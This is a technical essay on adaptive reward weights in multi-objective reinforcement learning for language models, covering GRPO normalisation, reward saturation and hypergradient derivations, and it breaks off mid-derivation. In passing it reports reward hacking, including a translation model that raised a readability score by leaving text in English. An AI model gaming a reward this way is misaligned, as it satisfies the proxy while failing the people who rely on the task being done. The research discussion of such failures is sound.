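# Adaptive reward weights in multi-objective reinforcement learning for language models

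## What reward weights do in policy-gradient training

Reinforcement learning trains a system by giving its behaviour a score, called the reward, and making higher-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers apply it to large language models late in training, after a model has learned to predict text, to improve its mathematics, code or conduct in conversation. They often use several rewards at once, such as one for a correct answer, one for putting that answer in the required place, and one for brevity. The training algorithm requires a single number for each response, so developers multiply each reward by a weight and add up the results. Adaptive reward weighting changes those weights during training, based on measurements from the run.

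### Reward components and their weighted sum

In reinforcement learning, a language model is a policy, a rule that gives every possible action a probability in every situation. Strictly, the action is the next token (a word or part of one) and the situation is the prompt plus the text so far (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026, *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*). But the scores that matter here arrive only when the response is complete, so treating the whole response as one action does little harm. Its probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

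A reward component is one of the separate scores that a response receives. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek used two of them to train the first version of its reasoning model. The accuracy reward came from checking the final answer or running the model's code against test cases, and the format reward depended on whether the reasoning sat between designated tags. A later version added a third component, the share of words in the reasoning that were in the target language, because the model had been mixing English and Chinese. Correctness is the primary objective here, meaning the main goal of training, while format and language consistency are auxiliary rewards. Auxiliary rewards can reduce performance. DeepSeek found that the language reward did so slightly, but kept it because people prefer readable reasoning.

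Wang, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *FedMOA*, a method for training one model across many separate machines, write the combination of $K$ components $r_k$ with weights $w_k$ as

$$r_w=\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k r_k,\qquad w_k\ge 0,\qquad \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k=1.$$

Turning several components into one number is called scalarisation. The two conditions on the weights confine them to the probability simplex, which is a line segment for two components and a triangle for three. One component can therefore gain weight only if another loses it.

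Many published rewards do not meet the second condition. DeepSeek used the unweighted sum of an accuracy score and a format score. *Iterative Visual Thinking and the Self-Correction Mirage in VLM Grounding* (2026), which trains a model to draw boxes around objects in images, adds 0.1 times a format score to a measure of how well the box overlaps the true one. Both works use an algorithm in which only the ratio of the weights affects the comparison between responses, so DeepSeek's sum is equivalent to weights of 0.5 and 0.5, and the other is equivalent to about 0.91 for overlap and 0.09 for format.

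### From a reward to an update

Training aims to raise the average reward $J(\theta)$, where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters. The difficulty is that a program that checks answers has no slope to follow. The parameters affect the reward only by changing which responses the model produces. The policy gradient gets round this with an identity from calculus: the derivative of a probability equals the probability times the derivative of its logarithm. The gradient then becomes an average over the model's own responses $y$ to a prompt $x$, and a sample of responses is enough to estimate it:

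$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[R(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big].$$

Policy-gradient training samples responses, finds for each one the parameter change that would make it more probable, and makes that change in proportion to the reward $R$. If $R$ is a weighted sum of component rewards, the gradient is a weighted sum of the components' gradients. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, write it as $\sum_k w_k\nabla J_k(\theta)$, where $\nabla J_k$ is the gradient that component $k$ would produce alone. Each reward weight therefore scales one component's effect on parameters that all the components share.

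Multiplying by the raw reward makes the gradient estimate noisy. If every reward is positive, each one pushes up the probability of its sampled response, and only the differences between the pushes are informative. Subtracting a baseline that does not depend on the response reduces the noise without changing the average gradient. The reward minus the baseline is called the advantage, and it measures how much better or worse the response did than expected. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the older standard method, estimates the baseline with a second network, the critic, which for language models has to be about as large as the model being trained.

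Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, does without the critic. It samples a group of $G$ responses to the same prompt, scores each of them, and computes

$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\mu}{\sigma},$$

where $\mu$ is the mean of the group's scores and $\sigma$ their standard deviation. A response above the group mean gets a positive advantage and becomes more likely; one below the mean becomes less likely. Every token in a response receives the same advantage. *DeepSeekMath* used groups of 64 and *DeepSeek-R1* groups of 16. GRPO also limits how far a single update can move the probabilities, and usually penalises drift from a reference copy of the model, but the reward weights appear in neither of these terms. They act only through $A_i$.

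### A group of four responses

Suppose a model generates four responses to one prompt, and the reward weights are 0.7 for accuracy and 0.3 for format. With each outcome written as (accuracy, format), one response is correct and well formatted (1,1), two are wrong but well formatted (0,1), and one is wrong and badly formatted (0,0). Their weighted scores are 1, 0.3, 0.3 and 0, with a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of √0.135, or about 0.367. Subtracting the mean from each score and dividing by the standard deviation gives advantages of about 1.63, −0.27, −0.27 and −1.09.

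The update therefore strongly favours the correct response, strongly discourages the one that failed at everything, and mildly discourages the two wrong answers in good format. Other weights, with the same four responses, give this:

| Weights (accuracy, format) | Correct, good format | Wrong, good format (two responses) | Wrong, bad format |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.1 | 1.72 | −0.49 | −0.74 |
| 0.7, 0.3 | 1.63 | −0.27 | −1.09 |
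| 0.5, 0.5 | 1.41 | 0 | −1.41 |
| 0.3, 0.7 | 1.09 | 0.27 | −1.63 |

The correct response scores 1 in every row, but its advantage falls as format gains weight because the other responses in the group score higher. The more important change is in the middle column. At equal weights the two wrong answers have no effect on the update, and once format carries more than half the weight, the update makes them more likely. Their advantage changes sign at one half in this group, but the threshold would be different in a group with a different mix of outcomes. This kind of sign change is what Shen and colleagues have in mind when they warn that a heavy auxiliary term can displace the primary objective.

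Doubling both weights would not change the table, because the numerator and the standard deviation would both double. The figures depend on how the software computes the standard deviation. *OR Else* (2026) lists this convention among the influences on the estimate, along with group size and the diversity of the rewards. In the 0.7 and 0.3 case, dividing the sum of squared deviations by three instead of four gives 1.41, −0.24, −0.24 and −0.94, so the steps are smaller but in the same proportions.

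The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that dividing by the standard deviation enlarges the advantages on questions where the responses vary little in correctness. The division also means that the gradient no longer splits as described above, because $\sigma$ depends on the weights and only the numerator remains a weighted sum. Some algorithms normalise each component separately before adding, which gives the weights a different effect. If all four responses score the same, the formula gives zero over zero. Implementations then set the advantage to zero, so the prompt contributes nothing to the reward-driven part of the update.

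### What a fixed sum can reach

Suppose training has three possible outcomes, with average accuracy and average brevity of (0.9, 0.2), (0.5, 0.5) and (0.2, 0.9). None beats another on both measures, so all three lie on the Pareto front, the set of outcomes in which no objective can improve without another getting worse. But no choice of weights makes the middle outcome best. If the weights sum to 1, its weighted sum is always 0.5, and at least one of the other two reaches 0.55 or more. The middle outcome lies in a dent in the front, and maximizing a weighted sum can reach only points where the front bulges outwards.

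Lu and colleagues base their theoretical case against fixed weights mainly on this known result, but the argument is weaker than it looks. A policy that answered in the first style half the time and in the third style otherwise would average (0.55, 0.55), which beats the middle outcome on both rewards, so the dent matters only where the model cannot learn such a mixture. The result also concerns the point that maximises the sum, whereas a real run stops after some hundreds or thousands of steps, often well short of any maximum. For runs of that length, the order in which the model learns things probably matters more than the shape of the front.

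### Why the weights are hard to choose in advance

Reward components differ in difficulty, and models learn them at different speeds, usually starting with format. *Unlocking Zero-Shot Geospatial Reasoning via Indirect Rewards* (2025), which uses GRPO to train a model to reason about places, reports that the share of well-formatted responses rose quickly to nearly its maximum, while the accuracy reward kept climbing until it levelled off near the end of training. In Wang and colleagues' federated runs, rewards for tags and output structure also soon approached their maximum, but accuracy stayed much lower and kept fluctuating.

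A reward component is saturated when its average is near its maximum, and the remaining gap is its headroom. Format rewards saturate faster than accuracy rewards, probably because they require the same few tokens on every prompt, so every group with mixed results pushes the model the same way. A correct answer requires different text for each problem, and on a hard problem all the responses in the group may be wrong, in which case the accuracy reward gives no signal.

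Wang and colleagues suggest that format rewards may dominate the early updates and hold accuracy back. Their curves are consistent with this but do not establish it. *GHPO* (2025) compares plain GRPO with a variant that gives the model guidance during training. Both reached a near-maximal format reward early and kept it, but the variant had a clearly higher accuracy reward at every stage. About 60% of the problems remained beyond the model's ability even later in training. Much of plain GRPO's low accuracy in that experiment came from the difficulty of the problems, which reweighting the format reward would not have changed.

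The order of learning also varies with the model. Lu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems, using one reward component at a time. Brevity reached its best level at about step 165. Clarity, which they scored by looking for explicit reasoning steps, did so only after step 240. On Mistral and Llama models, the same clarity reward saturated quickly. Weights that suit one model may therefore work poorly for another.

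Even on a single model, a reward's weight is a poor guide to the result. Lu and colleagues compared three fixed weightings of accuracy, brevity and clarity: (0.5, 0.25, 0.25), (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) and (0.25, 0.375, 0.375). In one set of GRPO runs, accuracy was 0.832, 0.832 and 0.837, so halving its weight did not lower it, and average length fell from 701 tokens to 687 and 650 as brevity gained weight. In a second set, with a different learning-rate schedule, accuracy was again nearly constant, but average lengths were 831, 861 and 842 tokens, so more weight on brevity did not shorten the responses. These figures are averages over each run's Pareto-optimal checkpoints, and selecting those checkpoints may narrow the differences between settings.

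Weights are even harder to choose when the reward has more components. *Iterative Visual Thinking and the Self-Correction Mirage in VLM Grounding* adopted its two-term reward after trying one with six components and 15 tunable parameters. With the six-component reward, GRPO training was unstable and the components' contributions partly cancelled each other out.

### Fixed, scheduled and adaptive weights

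Most developers still fix the weights before training. *DSPO* (2026), which trains models to reason about emotions, is typical. It adds up four rewards, each with a weight that the developers set by hand. Fixed weights keep the objective the same throughout training, so a rise in the total reward always means the same thing. But developers have to search for good weights, with a full training run for each setting they try.

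A preset schedule changes the weights at times that the developers choose in advance. DeepSeek did something close to this in the second reinforcement-learning stage of its model. The stage ran for 1,700 steps, and rewards from a learned model of human preferences were used only in the last 400, so their weight was effectively zero before then. The training data also changed at that point. DeepSeek introduced these rewards late because longer training on them risked reward hacking, where the model raises the score without doing what the score was meant to measure. A preset schedule relies on knowing from earlier runs when such problems start, and it cannot adjust if a new model learns faster or slower.

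Adaptive rules use signals from the training run to decide when to change the weights. Some use gradients. *FedMOA* raises or lowers a component's weight depending on whether its successive gradients agree, a rule adapted from hypergradient methods, while Lu and colleagues compare the gradients of different components. Others use the rewards themselves. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026), for example, moves effort away from saturated components. These rules still need some numbers set by hand. The rule in *FedMOA* has a step size, set to 0.01 in its experiments, and Lu and colleagues searched over three values of a factor that controls how sharply their weights can change.

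## How normalisation and saturation change the influence of a fixed weight

GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation can cancel a reward weight. Suppose all four responses to a prompt are wrong, and two of them are well formatted. With weights of 0.7 for accuracy and 0.3 for format, the scores are 0.3, 0.3, 0 and 0. Their mean and standard deviation are both 0.15, so the advantages are 1, 1, −1 and −1. With a format weight of 0.03, the advantages are the same. Because accuracy does not vary within the group, format alone determines the update, and any positive format weight produces the same advantages.

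*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) describes a severe case in training language-model agents. The developers added a reward for prediction at every step of a task and multiplied it by a small coefficient. They tried three coefficients across a tenfold range, and each time training collapsed and the advantages reached a size of about 7 to 9. The advantages could grow this large because the software normalised over individual steps instead of whole responses, but normalisation cancels the coefficient in either case.

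### How variance acts as a second weight

When several components vary within a group, the weights do matter, but so does the spread of each component. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, derive the correlation between one component and the GRPO advantage in a very large group. If the components are uncorrelated with one another, and $\sigma_k$ is the standard deviation of component $k$, their result with the weights written out is

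$$\mathrm{Corr}(r_k,A)=\frac{w_k\sigma_k}{\sqrt{\sum_j w_j^2\sigma_j^2}}.$$

The squares of these correlations add up to one, so each square is that component's share of the advantage's variance. For a reward of 0 or 1 with pass rate $p$, the standard deviation is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. If half the responses are correct and 95% are well formatted, the standard deviations are 0.5 and about 0.22. With equal weights, accuracy then accounts for 84% of the variance and format for 16%. Equal shares would require weights of about 0.3 for accuracy and 0.7 for format. These shares describe only the advantages, and the parameter change also depends on how far the favoured responses differ from the others.

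MO-GRPO divides each reward component by its own standard deviation before adding the components together. With $K$ uncorrelated components and equal weights, every component has a correlation of $1/\sqrt{K}$ with the advantage. Multiplying one reward by ten, or adding a constant to it, has no effect. When components are correlated, the formula also includes the correlations between them, and a component that tends to fall when the others rise has less influence.

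The main experiment trained three models of about 3 billion parameters to translate English into easily readable Japanese. One reward was BLEURT, a learned measure of translation accuracy, and the other was jReadability, which scores how easy Japanese text is to read. Readability scores varied more within groups than BLEURT scores did. For Llama, GRPO raised readability from 0.67 to 0.90, while BLEURT fell from 0.65 to 0.60. The model had learned to leave the text in English, which jReadability scored as very readable Japanese. MO-GRPO ended at 0.69 for readability and 0.66 for BLEURT. GPT-4o-mini, acting as judge, preferred the GRPO model to the original in 35.6% of comparisons, and the MO-GRPO model to the original in 68.8%.

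A similar failure occurred in translation into Chinese, again with Llama. The share of output that was not in Chinese rose from 14.7% to 68.7% under GRPO and fell to 5.6% under MO-GRPO. But when Ichihara and colleagues added a large penalty for output in the wrong language, the share under GRPO fell to 1.2%, and GRPO's win rate rose to 71.5%, against 74.0% for MO-GRPO. Fixing the flaw in the reward removed most of the difference between the methods, so most of the damage required both a high-variance reward and a flaw in that reward. The judge's figures also need some caution, because for Qwen, MO-GRPO won 88.8% of comparisons with the original model although BLEURT had not changed and readability had risen by only 0.01.

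When rewards conflict, giving them equal influence can also lead to little progress on either. On general instructions, Ichihara and colleagues combined a reward model that tends to prefer long answers with a reward for matching a reference length. MO-GRPO barely changed Llama's scores on either measure. They consider this the right outcome for conflicting rewards. It may be if both rewards matter equally, but a developer with a clear primary objective would probably disagree.

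### Normalising each component separately

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) reached nearly the same method in *GDPO* while addressing a different problem. Under equal weights, a correct but badly formatted response, (1,0), has the same total reward as a wrong but well-formatted one, (0,1), so GRPO gives them the same advantage. The conference page for *GDPO* uses the example of an accurate but verbose answer and a brief but wrong one.

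GDPO normalises each component within the group, multiplies the result by the component's weight, and then adds:

$$A_i=\sum_{k=1}^{K}w_k\,\frac{r_{k,i}-\mu_k}{\sigma_k}.$$

It then normalises the sums across the whole batch of prompts, which keeps their overall size stable when developers add more rewards. MO-GRPO lacks this last step.

In a group with outcomes (1,0), (0,1), (0,1) and (0,0), where the first number is correctness and the second is format, GRPO on the sum gives advantages of 0.58, 0.58, 0.58 and −1.73. Normalising the two components separately and adding them gives 0.73, 0.42, 0.42 and −1.58 before the batch step. The correct response now has the largest advantage, but only because correctness is rarer than good format in this group. If two responses were correct and one well formatted, the formatted one would have the largest advantage. Separate normalisation therefore distinguishes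 outcomes by their rarity, and a preference for correctness still has to come from the weights. Weights of 0.7 and 0.3 would also have separated (1,0) from (0,1) under ordinary GRPO.

Liu and colleagues tested the method on three kinds of task. For tool calling, where a model chooses a function and fills in its parameters, they trained two Qwen2.5 models for 100 steps and averaged five runs. Average accuracy for the 1.5B model was 30.2% with GRPO and 32.8% with GDPO, and the share of correctly formatted outputs rose from 76.3% to 80.7%. For the 3B model, accuracy rose from 39.2% to 40.9% and correct formatting from 81.6% to 82.2%.

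They also tried GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation. The 1.5B model's accuracy was 29.3%, but none of its responses had the correct format. This may be because correctness ran from −3 to 3 and format only from 0 to 1, so scores differed little within groups where only format varied. Division scales those differences up to match the spread in other groups. Without it, the groups that varied in correctness probably dominated the batch.

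In mathematics, one reward was for a correct answer and the other for staying within 4,000 tokens. The models trained for 500 steps. The results on AIME, a difficult competition, were as follows.

| Model | Accuracy before training | GRPO | GDPO | Over 4,000 tokens before training | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8% | 23.1% | 29.4% | 91.5% | 10.8% | 6.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4% | 50.2% | 53.1% | 85.6% | 2.1% | 0.2% |
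| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7% | 54.6% | 56.9% | 71.3% | 2.5% | 0.1% |

GDPO did better than GRPO on both measures for all three models, but none of the models regained its original accuracy. GDPO's advantage was less consistent on easier tests. GRPO was more accurate for the 7B model on MATH (94.1% against 93.9%) and for the Qwen model on AMC (85.2% against 84.3%).

In the coding experiment, the 7B model was trained with one reward for the share of test cases passed and a length reward given only for fully correct code. GDPO's pass rates were higher on all four test sets, by 1.1 to 3.3 percentage points. With a third reward for code that ran without errors, the two methods' pass rates differed by at most 0.7 points, and GDPO's benefit was mainly fewer overlong responses and slightly fewer bugs.

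Liu and colleagues held the 7B model's correctness weight at 1 and reduced its length weight from 1 to 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. The share of overlong AIME answers changed by no more than 1.3 points at 0.75 and 0.5 under either method, and clearly increased only at 0.25. Separate normalisation alone did not make the final behaviour proportional to the weights, because the length reward was so easy that the model could maximise it even at a reduced weight.

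Two other sources report different results from separate normalisation. *Two is better than one* (2026) compares it with normalising the sum, keeping everything else the same, for a 1.5B model trained on one reward for clustering and format and another for the model's certainty. Peak accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, was 73.0% with separate normalisation and 69.4% without it. In contrast, *What Broke & Why* (2026), a summary of one team's training logs, records four failed variants of a method also called GDPO, none of which beat a baseline that gated auxiliary rewards behind correctness. This is weak evidence against the method of Liu and colleagues, because the acronym stands for something different there and two of the failures involved crashes or memory limits. Still, the team attributed the simplest variant's failure to five separately normalised components diluting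 the correctness signal. That explanation is consistent with Ichihara and colleagues' formula, in which correctness contributes only a fifth of the advantage's variance when it is one of five uncorrelated components with equal weights.

### Correlated components

In code generation, the rewards for compiling, running and passing tests tend to rise together. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the summed reward. The variance of that sum includes the covariance of every pair of rewards, so the divisor is larger when the rewards rise together, and rewards with large scales account for most of it. *CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) keeps the weighted sum of centred rewards but divides it by the square root of the sum of all pairwise correlations, so a reward's scale no longer affects the denominator.

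This multiplies every advantage within a group by the same factor, so it changes how much each group counts in the batch but not the components' relative influence within the group. In the group of four wrong answers above, only format varies, and the sum of correlations is 1. CorrGRPO gives advantages of 0.15 and −0.15, and a smaller format weight would shrink them further, whereas ordinary GRPO gives 1 and −1 for any positive format weight.

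On code generation with seven rewards, CorrGRPO raised the average share of problems solved at the first attempt by 0.8 to 4.2 percentage points over GRPO across four model sizes. The largest model reached 51.5% with CorrGRPO, compared with 47.3% with GRPO and 48.9% with GDPO. Hu and colleagues also report gains in tool calling and in agents' resistance to malicious instructions. However, the 1.5B coding model did worse than GRPO on two of the four tests.

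### Saturation in groups of eight

Saturation changes a component's influence even if its weight and the normalisation method stay fixed. Consider a reward of 0 or 1 and groups of eight responses. If a fraction $\hat p$ of the group passes, *SPPO* (2026) gives the advantages as

$$A_{\text{pass}}=\sqrt{\frac{1-\hat p}{\hat p}},\qquad A_{\text{fail}}=-\sqrt{\frac{\hat p}{1-\hat p}}.$$

With four passes and four failures, the normalised rewards are 1 for each pass and −1 for each failure. With seven passes and one failure, each pass gets +0.38 and the failure gets −2.65. If all eight pass, the component contributes nothing.

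The single failure has a large advantage, but the whole group's update is smaller than it would be after an even split. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, show that for one binary reward the update is

$$g=\sigma(\bar s_+-\bar s_-),\qquad \sigma=\frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G},$$

where $k$ of the $G$ responses pass, and $\bar s_+$ and $\bar s_-$ are the average directions in parameter space that would make the passing and failing responses more likely. The multiplier is 0.5 for an even split and 0.33 for seven passes out of eight.

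As the pass rate rises, mixed groups also become less common. If each response passes independently with probability $p$, all eight pass with probability $p^8$ and all fail with probability $(1-p)^8$; otherwise the group is mixed. The last column below shows the average of Bay and Yearick's multiplier over all possible groups, with unanimous groups counted as zero.

| Pass rate | Chance of a mixed group of eight | Average multiplier |
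|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99% | 0.46 |
| 0.95 or 0.05 | 34% | 0.12 |
| 0.99 or 0.01 | 8% | 0.026 |

A binary reward whose success rate rises from 50% to 95% therefore loses about three quarters of its average update size, and by 99% it has lost about 94%. These figures assume that the reward's direction term keeps the same length and that no other reward is used.

These probabilities apply to a single prompt. When prompts differ in difficulty, the share of mixed groups is lower than the formula gives for the average pass rate. For example, if every response passes on 95% of prompts and every response fails on the rest, the average pass rate is 95% but no group is mixed. On Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with recorded solve rates, Bay and Yearick calculate that 44% of groups of eight would be all passes or all failures.

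Larger groups delay this loss of influence. At a pass rate of 95%, 56% of groups of 16 contain both passes and failures, compared with 96% of groups of 64, the size used in *DeepSeekMath*. A component can therefore lose almost all its influence in one training setup while remaining active in another with the same weights and average score.

### A hard objective and an easy auxiliary

The formula for mixed groups gives the same result when the pass and failure rates are swapped, so a primary objective that succeeds 5% of the time produces mixed groups as often as an auxiliary reward that succeeds 95% of the time. When one response in eight is correct, it gets an advantage of +2.65 and each wrong one gets −0.38, the same sizes as in the format case but with the signs reversed. Accuracy has a headroom of 0.95 and format only 0.05, but neither the number of mixed groups nor the size of the advantages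 reflects this difference.

Rare successes can also differ in quality. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) points out that a correct answer to a hard question may come from guessing, especially if there are few possible answers. In a group of 16 responses with one success, the successful response gets an advantage of 3.87 whether it came from correct reasoning or a guess. Giving a hard objective more weight will amplify the signal in both cases.

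With summed rewards, a nearly saturated auxiliary reward, such as one for format, has more influence when accuracy is low. Suppose 5% of responses are accurate and 95% are correctly formatted, independently of each other. In groups of eight responses, neither reward varies for 44% of prompts, both vary for 11%, only accuracy varies for 22%, and only format varies for 22%. When only format varies, its weight cancels, as it did among the four wrong answers, so reducing it from 0.3 to 0.03 has no effect in those groups. If accuracy were 50%, format alone would vary in only about 0.3% of groups.

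Separate normalisation makes the weight count again in such groups, but it gives a nearly saturated component more influence where both components vary. Suppose four of eight responses are correct and seven are well formatted, and the one badly formatted response is correct. The advantages before any batch step are:

| Response | Sum, weights 0.7 and 0.3 | Separate, 0.7 and 0.3 | Sum, equal weights | Separate, equal weights |
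|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, good format (three) | 1.19 | 0.81 | 1.29 | 0.69 |
| Correct, bad format (one) | 0.27 | −0.09 | −0.77 | −0.82 |
| Wrong, good format (four) | −0.96 | −0.59 | −0.77 | −0.31 |

At weights of 0.7 and 0.3, GRPO on the sum encourages the correct response with the formatting error, while separate normalisation slightly discourages it. At equal weights, separate normalisation penalises that response more than twice as heavily as a wrong answer. This happens because dividing by the format reward's small standard deviation magnifies the single formatting failure. A reward may have low variance because training has neglected it, as in the translation experiment, or because the model has almost mastered it, and separate normalisation treats both cases the same way.

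### What an adaptive rule has to correct

A saturated component has no effect when every response passes, but it pushes strongly against an occasional failure. This can help maintain behaviour the model has already learned. In Liu and colleagues' mathematics runs with the 1.5B model, the length reward was close to its maximum after about 100 steps, but under GRPO the longest responses began to grow sharply after about 400 steps, and correctness declined too. A rule that cut the weight of every saturated reward to zero would remove the pressure against such lapses.

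An adaptive rule can work only if changing a weight changes the update. When GRPO sums the rewards and divides by the group standard deviation, no positive weight can reduce the effect of the format reward in groups where only format varies. Applying the weights after normalising each reward separately solves this problem, though the final batch normalisation can partly offset the loss of influence as rewards saturate. For a single reward, *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* shows that this step multiplies the advantages in mixed groups by $\sqrt{B/M}$, where $M$ of the batch's $B$ groups are mixed. The factor is about 1.7 at a pass rate of 95% and 3.6 at 99%. With several rewards, the step scales them all by the same factor, so it enlarges the total without changing their proportions.

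The rule also needs information about headroom, because variance is the same at success rates of 5% and 95%. Rules that discount saturated components estimate headroom from the average score. A flat reward curve is not enough to show saturation, since a reward can stop rising well below its maximum. The first reward to level off may not be an auxiliary one. In a tool-calling run with equal weights, *SAW* (2026) found that correctness levelled off quickly while format was still changing. The size of a component's gradient has the same limitation as its variance, because a hard objective and an almost mastered one can produce updates of equal size. A rule that uses gradients must therefore also use their direction.

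## Deriving a hypergradient for reward weights

A hypergradient is the derivative of performance after an update with respect to a setting used in that update. For a reward weight, it estimates how much performance after the last training step would have changed if that reward component had counted slightly more. The calculation compares the directions of gradients, so it can distinguish components whose gradients have the same length. Researchers first used hypergradients to adjust the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the parameters.

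### Hypergradient descent for learning rates

Gradient descent lowers a loss $f$ by moving the parameters against its gradient:

$$\theta_t=\theta_{t-1}-\alpha\,\nabla f(\theta_{t-1}),$$

where $\alpha$ is the learning rate. Baydin, Martínez Rubio and colleagues (2017), in *Online Learning Rate Adaptation with Hypergradient Descent*, asked how the loss at the new point depends on $\alpha$. A slightly larger $\alpha$ would have carried the parameters slightly further along the same line, so the chain rule gives

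$$\frac{\partial f(\theta_t)}{\partial\alpha}=-\nabla f(\theta_t)\cdot\nabla f(\theta_{t-1}).$$

The product on the right is an inner product, the sum of the entry-by-entry products of the two gradients. It is positive when the gradients point in broadly the same direction, which means the loss was still falling along the line of the last step and a longer step would have lowered it further. A negative inner product means the step went past the lowest point on that line. The rule therefore adds a small multiple of the inner product to the learning rate.

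The loss $f(\theta)=\theta^2/2$, whose gradient is $\theta$, shows this in one dimension. Starting from $\theta=1$, a step with a learning rate of 0.5 leads to $\theta=0.5$. The gradients before and after the step are 1 and 0.5, so their product is positive and the rate goes up. A rate of 1.5 leads to $\theta=-0.5$, so the product is negative and the rate goes down. A rate of 1 reaches the minimum in one step, where the product is zero.

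The second gradient becomes available only after the step, so the correction applies to the next learning rate. Baydin and colleagues therefore assume that the best rate changes little from one step to the next. They also assume, when gradients come from random samples of data, that the noise in one step is independent of the noise in earlier steps. The method needs only one stored gradient and one inner product per step. A multiplicative version divides the inner product by the lengths of both vectors, so rescaling the loss does not change the correction.

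Baydin and colleagues tested the adaptive rule on handwritten digit recognition, starting from learning rates between 0.1 and 0.000001. From each starting point, the rule brought training closer to the results of a well-tuned rate. They credit Luís Almeida and co-workers with finding the same procedure in 1998. The method long had little theory behind it, and *Provable and Practical Online Learning Rate Adaptation with Hypergradient Descent* (2025) claims to provide the first rigorous foundation.

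### Meta-gradients in reinforcement learning

Xu, van Hasselt and Silver (2018), in *Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning*, applied the same idea to settings that define what an agent learns from. The main one was the discount factor, which determines how much distant rewards count. Their agent updates its parameters on one sample of experience and then measures its performance on a later sample. Differentiating that performance through the update shows how the setting affected it. With $\phi$ for the setting and $\theta'$ for the updated parameters, the meta-gradient is

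$$\frac{\partial J'(\theta',\phi')}{\partial\phi}=\frac{\partial J'(\theta',\phi')}{\partial\theta'}\,\frac{d\theta'}{d\phi}.$$

The performance measure $J'$ uses its own fixed copy of the setting, $\phi'$. Otherwise the agent could raise its score by changing how the score is computed.

A setting also affects the current parameters through all the earlier updates, and computing that influence exactly requires second derivatives of a large network. Xu and colleagues approximated it with a running sum that gives older updates progressively less weight. If the sum includes only the latest update, the calculation covers a single step, as in hypergradient descent, and they considered that often sufficient. Their agent set a record across 57 Atari games, each played for 200 million frames.

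Zheng, Vuorio and colleagues used the method to learn weights on rewards in *Adaptive Pairwise Weights for Temporal Credit Assignment* (2021). Each weight determined how much a reward at one moment counted towards an action at an earlier one, so the weights distinguished between times rather than kinds of reward. The outer objective was the ordinary return, without the learned weights. They measured it on a new episode played by the updated agent, then reused that episode for the next update to save data.

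### The derivative for a reward weight

With $g_k=\nabla J_k$ for the gradient of component $k$'s average reward, one training step on the weighted sum gives

$$\theta^+=\theta+\alpha\sum_{k=1}^{K}w_k\,g_k(\theta).$$

The sign is positive because training raises rewards. Increasing $w_k$ by a small amount shifts the new parameters by that amount times $\alpha g_k(\theta)$. For any outer objective $F$, the quantity that the weights are meant to improve, the chain rule gives

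$$\frac{\partial F(\theta^+)}{\partial w_k}=\alpha\,\nabla F(\theta^+)\cdot g_k(\theta).$$

The first gradient gives the direction that would improve $F$ after the step, and the second gives the direction in which component $k$ pushed the parameters during the step. If the two directions align, more weight on $k$ would have left $F$ higher.

Because the weights must sum to one, each weight changes in proportion to its derivative minus the average of all $K$ derivatives, except at the edges of the simplex. A component with a positive derivative therefore loses weight if the others' derivatives are larger on average.

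For a small step, $F(\theta^+)$ is approximately $F(\theta)+\alpha\sum_k w_k\nabla F(\theta)\cdot g_k(\theta)$, which is linear in the weights. The best weights for that step would therefore put all the weight on the component whose $g_k(\theta)$ has the largest inner product with $\nabla F(\theta)$. Over training, the weights stay mixed only if the corrections to them are small or the ranking of the components changes.

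The derivation assumes that doubling a weight doubles that component's part of the update. This is true if the software normalises each component separately before applying the weights and does no further normalisation. It is false for GRPO on the summed reward, because the standard deviation $\sigma$ also depends on the weights. Differentiating the advantage of response $i$ in a group of $G$ gives

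$$\frac{\partial A_i}{\partial w_k}=\frac{1}{\sigma}\left[(r_{k,i}-\mu_k)-A_i\cdot\frac1G\sum_{j=1}^{G}A_j\,(r_{k,j}-\mu_k)\right].$$

The second term removes the part of component $k$ that reproduces the current advantages. In the earlier group of four wrong answers, where only format varied, the two terms cancel, so the derivative is correctly zero. A rule that computes a separate gradient for each component and ignores $\sigma$ would still produce a non-zero signal there.

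### Choosing the outer objective

Suppose a model has only two parameters and its reward has three components, accuracy, format and brevity. The components' gradients are (1, 0), (0.5, 2) and (−0.5, 1), so training on format helps accuracy a little and training on brevity harms it. The reward weights are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, the average scores are 0.4, 0.95 and 0.6, and the learning rate is 0.01. If the step hardly changes the gradients or scores, the derivatives are as follows.

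| Outer objective | Accuracy | Format | Brevity | Gains weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy alone | 0.010 | 0.005 | −0.005 | Accuracy, format |
| Weighted sum, outer weights fixed at 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.006 | 0.015 | 0.003 | Format |
| Weighted sum, outer weights vary | 0.406 | 0.965 | 0.603 | Format |
| Each component's own score | 0.010 | 0.043 | 0.013 | Format |

When $F$ is the primary objective, an auxiliary reward can gain weight only by helping accuracy, and even then it may not. With two components, it gains weight only if its gradient's inner product with accuracy's gradient exceeds the latter's squared length. For example, if accuracy and format were the only components, format's 0.005 would be below the average of 0.0075, so format would lose weight despite being useful. This choice of $F$ therefore suits auxiliary rewards whose only purpose is to improve accuracy. DeepSeek's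 language reward, which slightly reduced performance, would probably lose weight.

A developer who also values the auxiliary properties can use a weighted sum $F=\sum_j v_jJ_j$ with fixed outer weights $v_j$. The derivative is then

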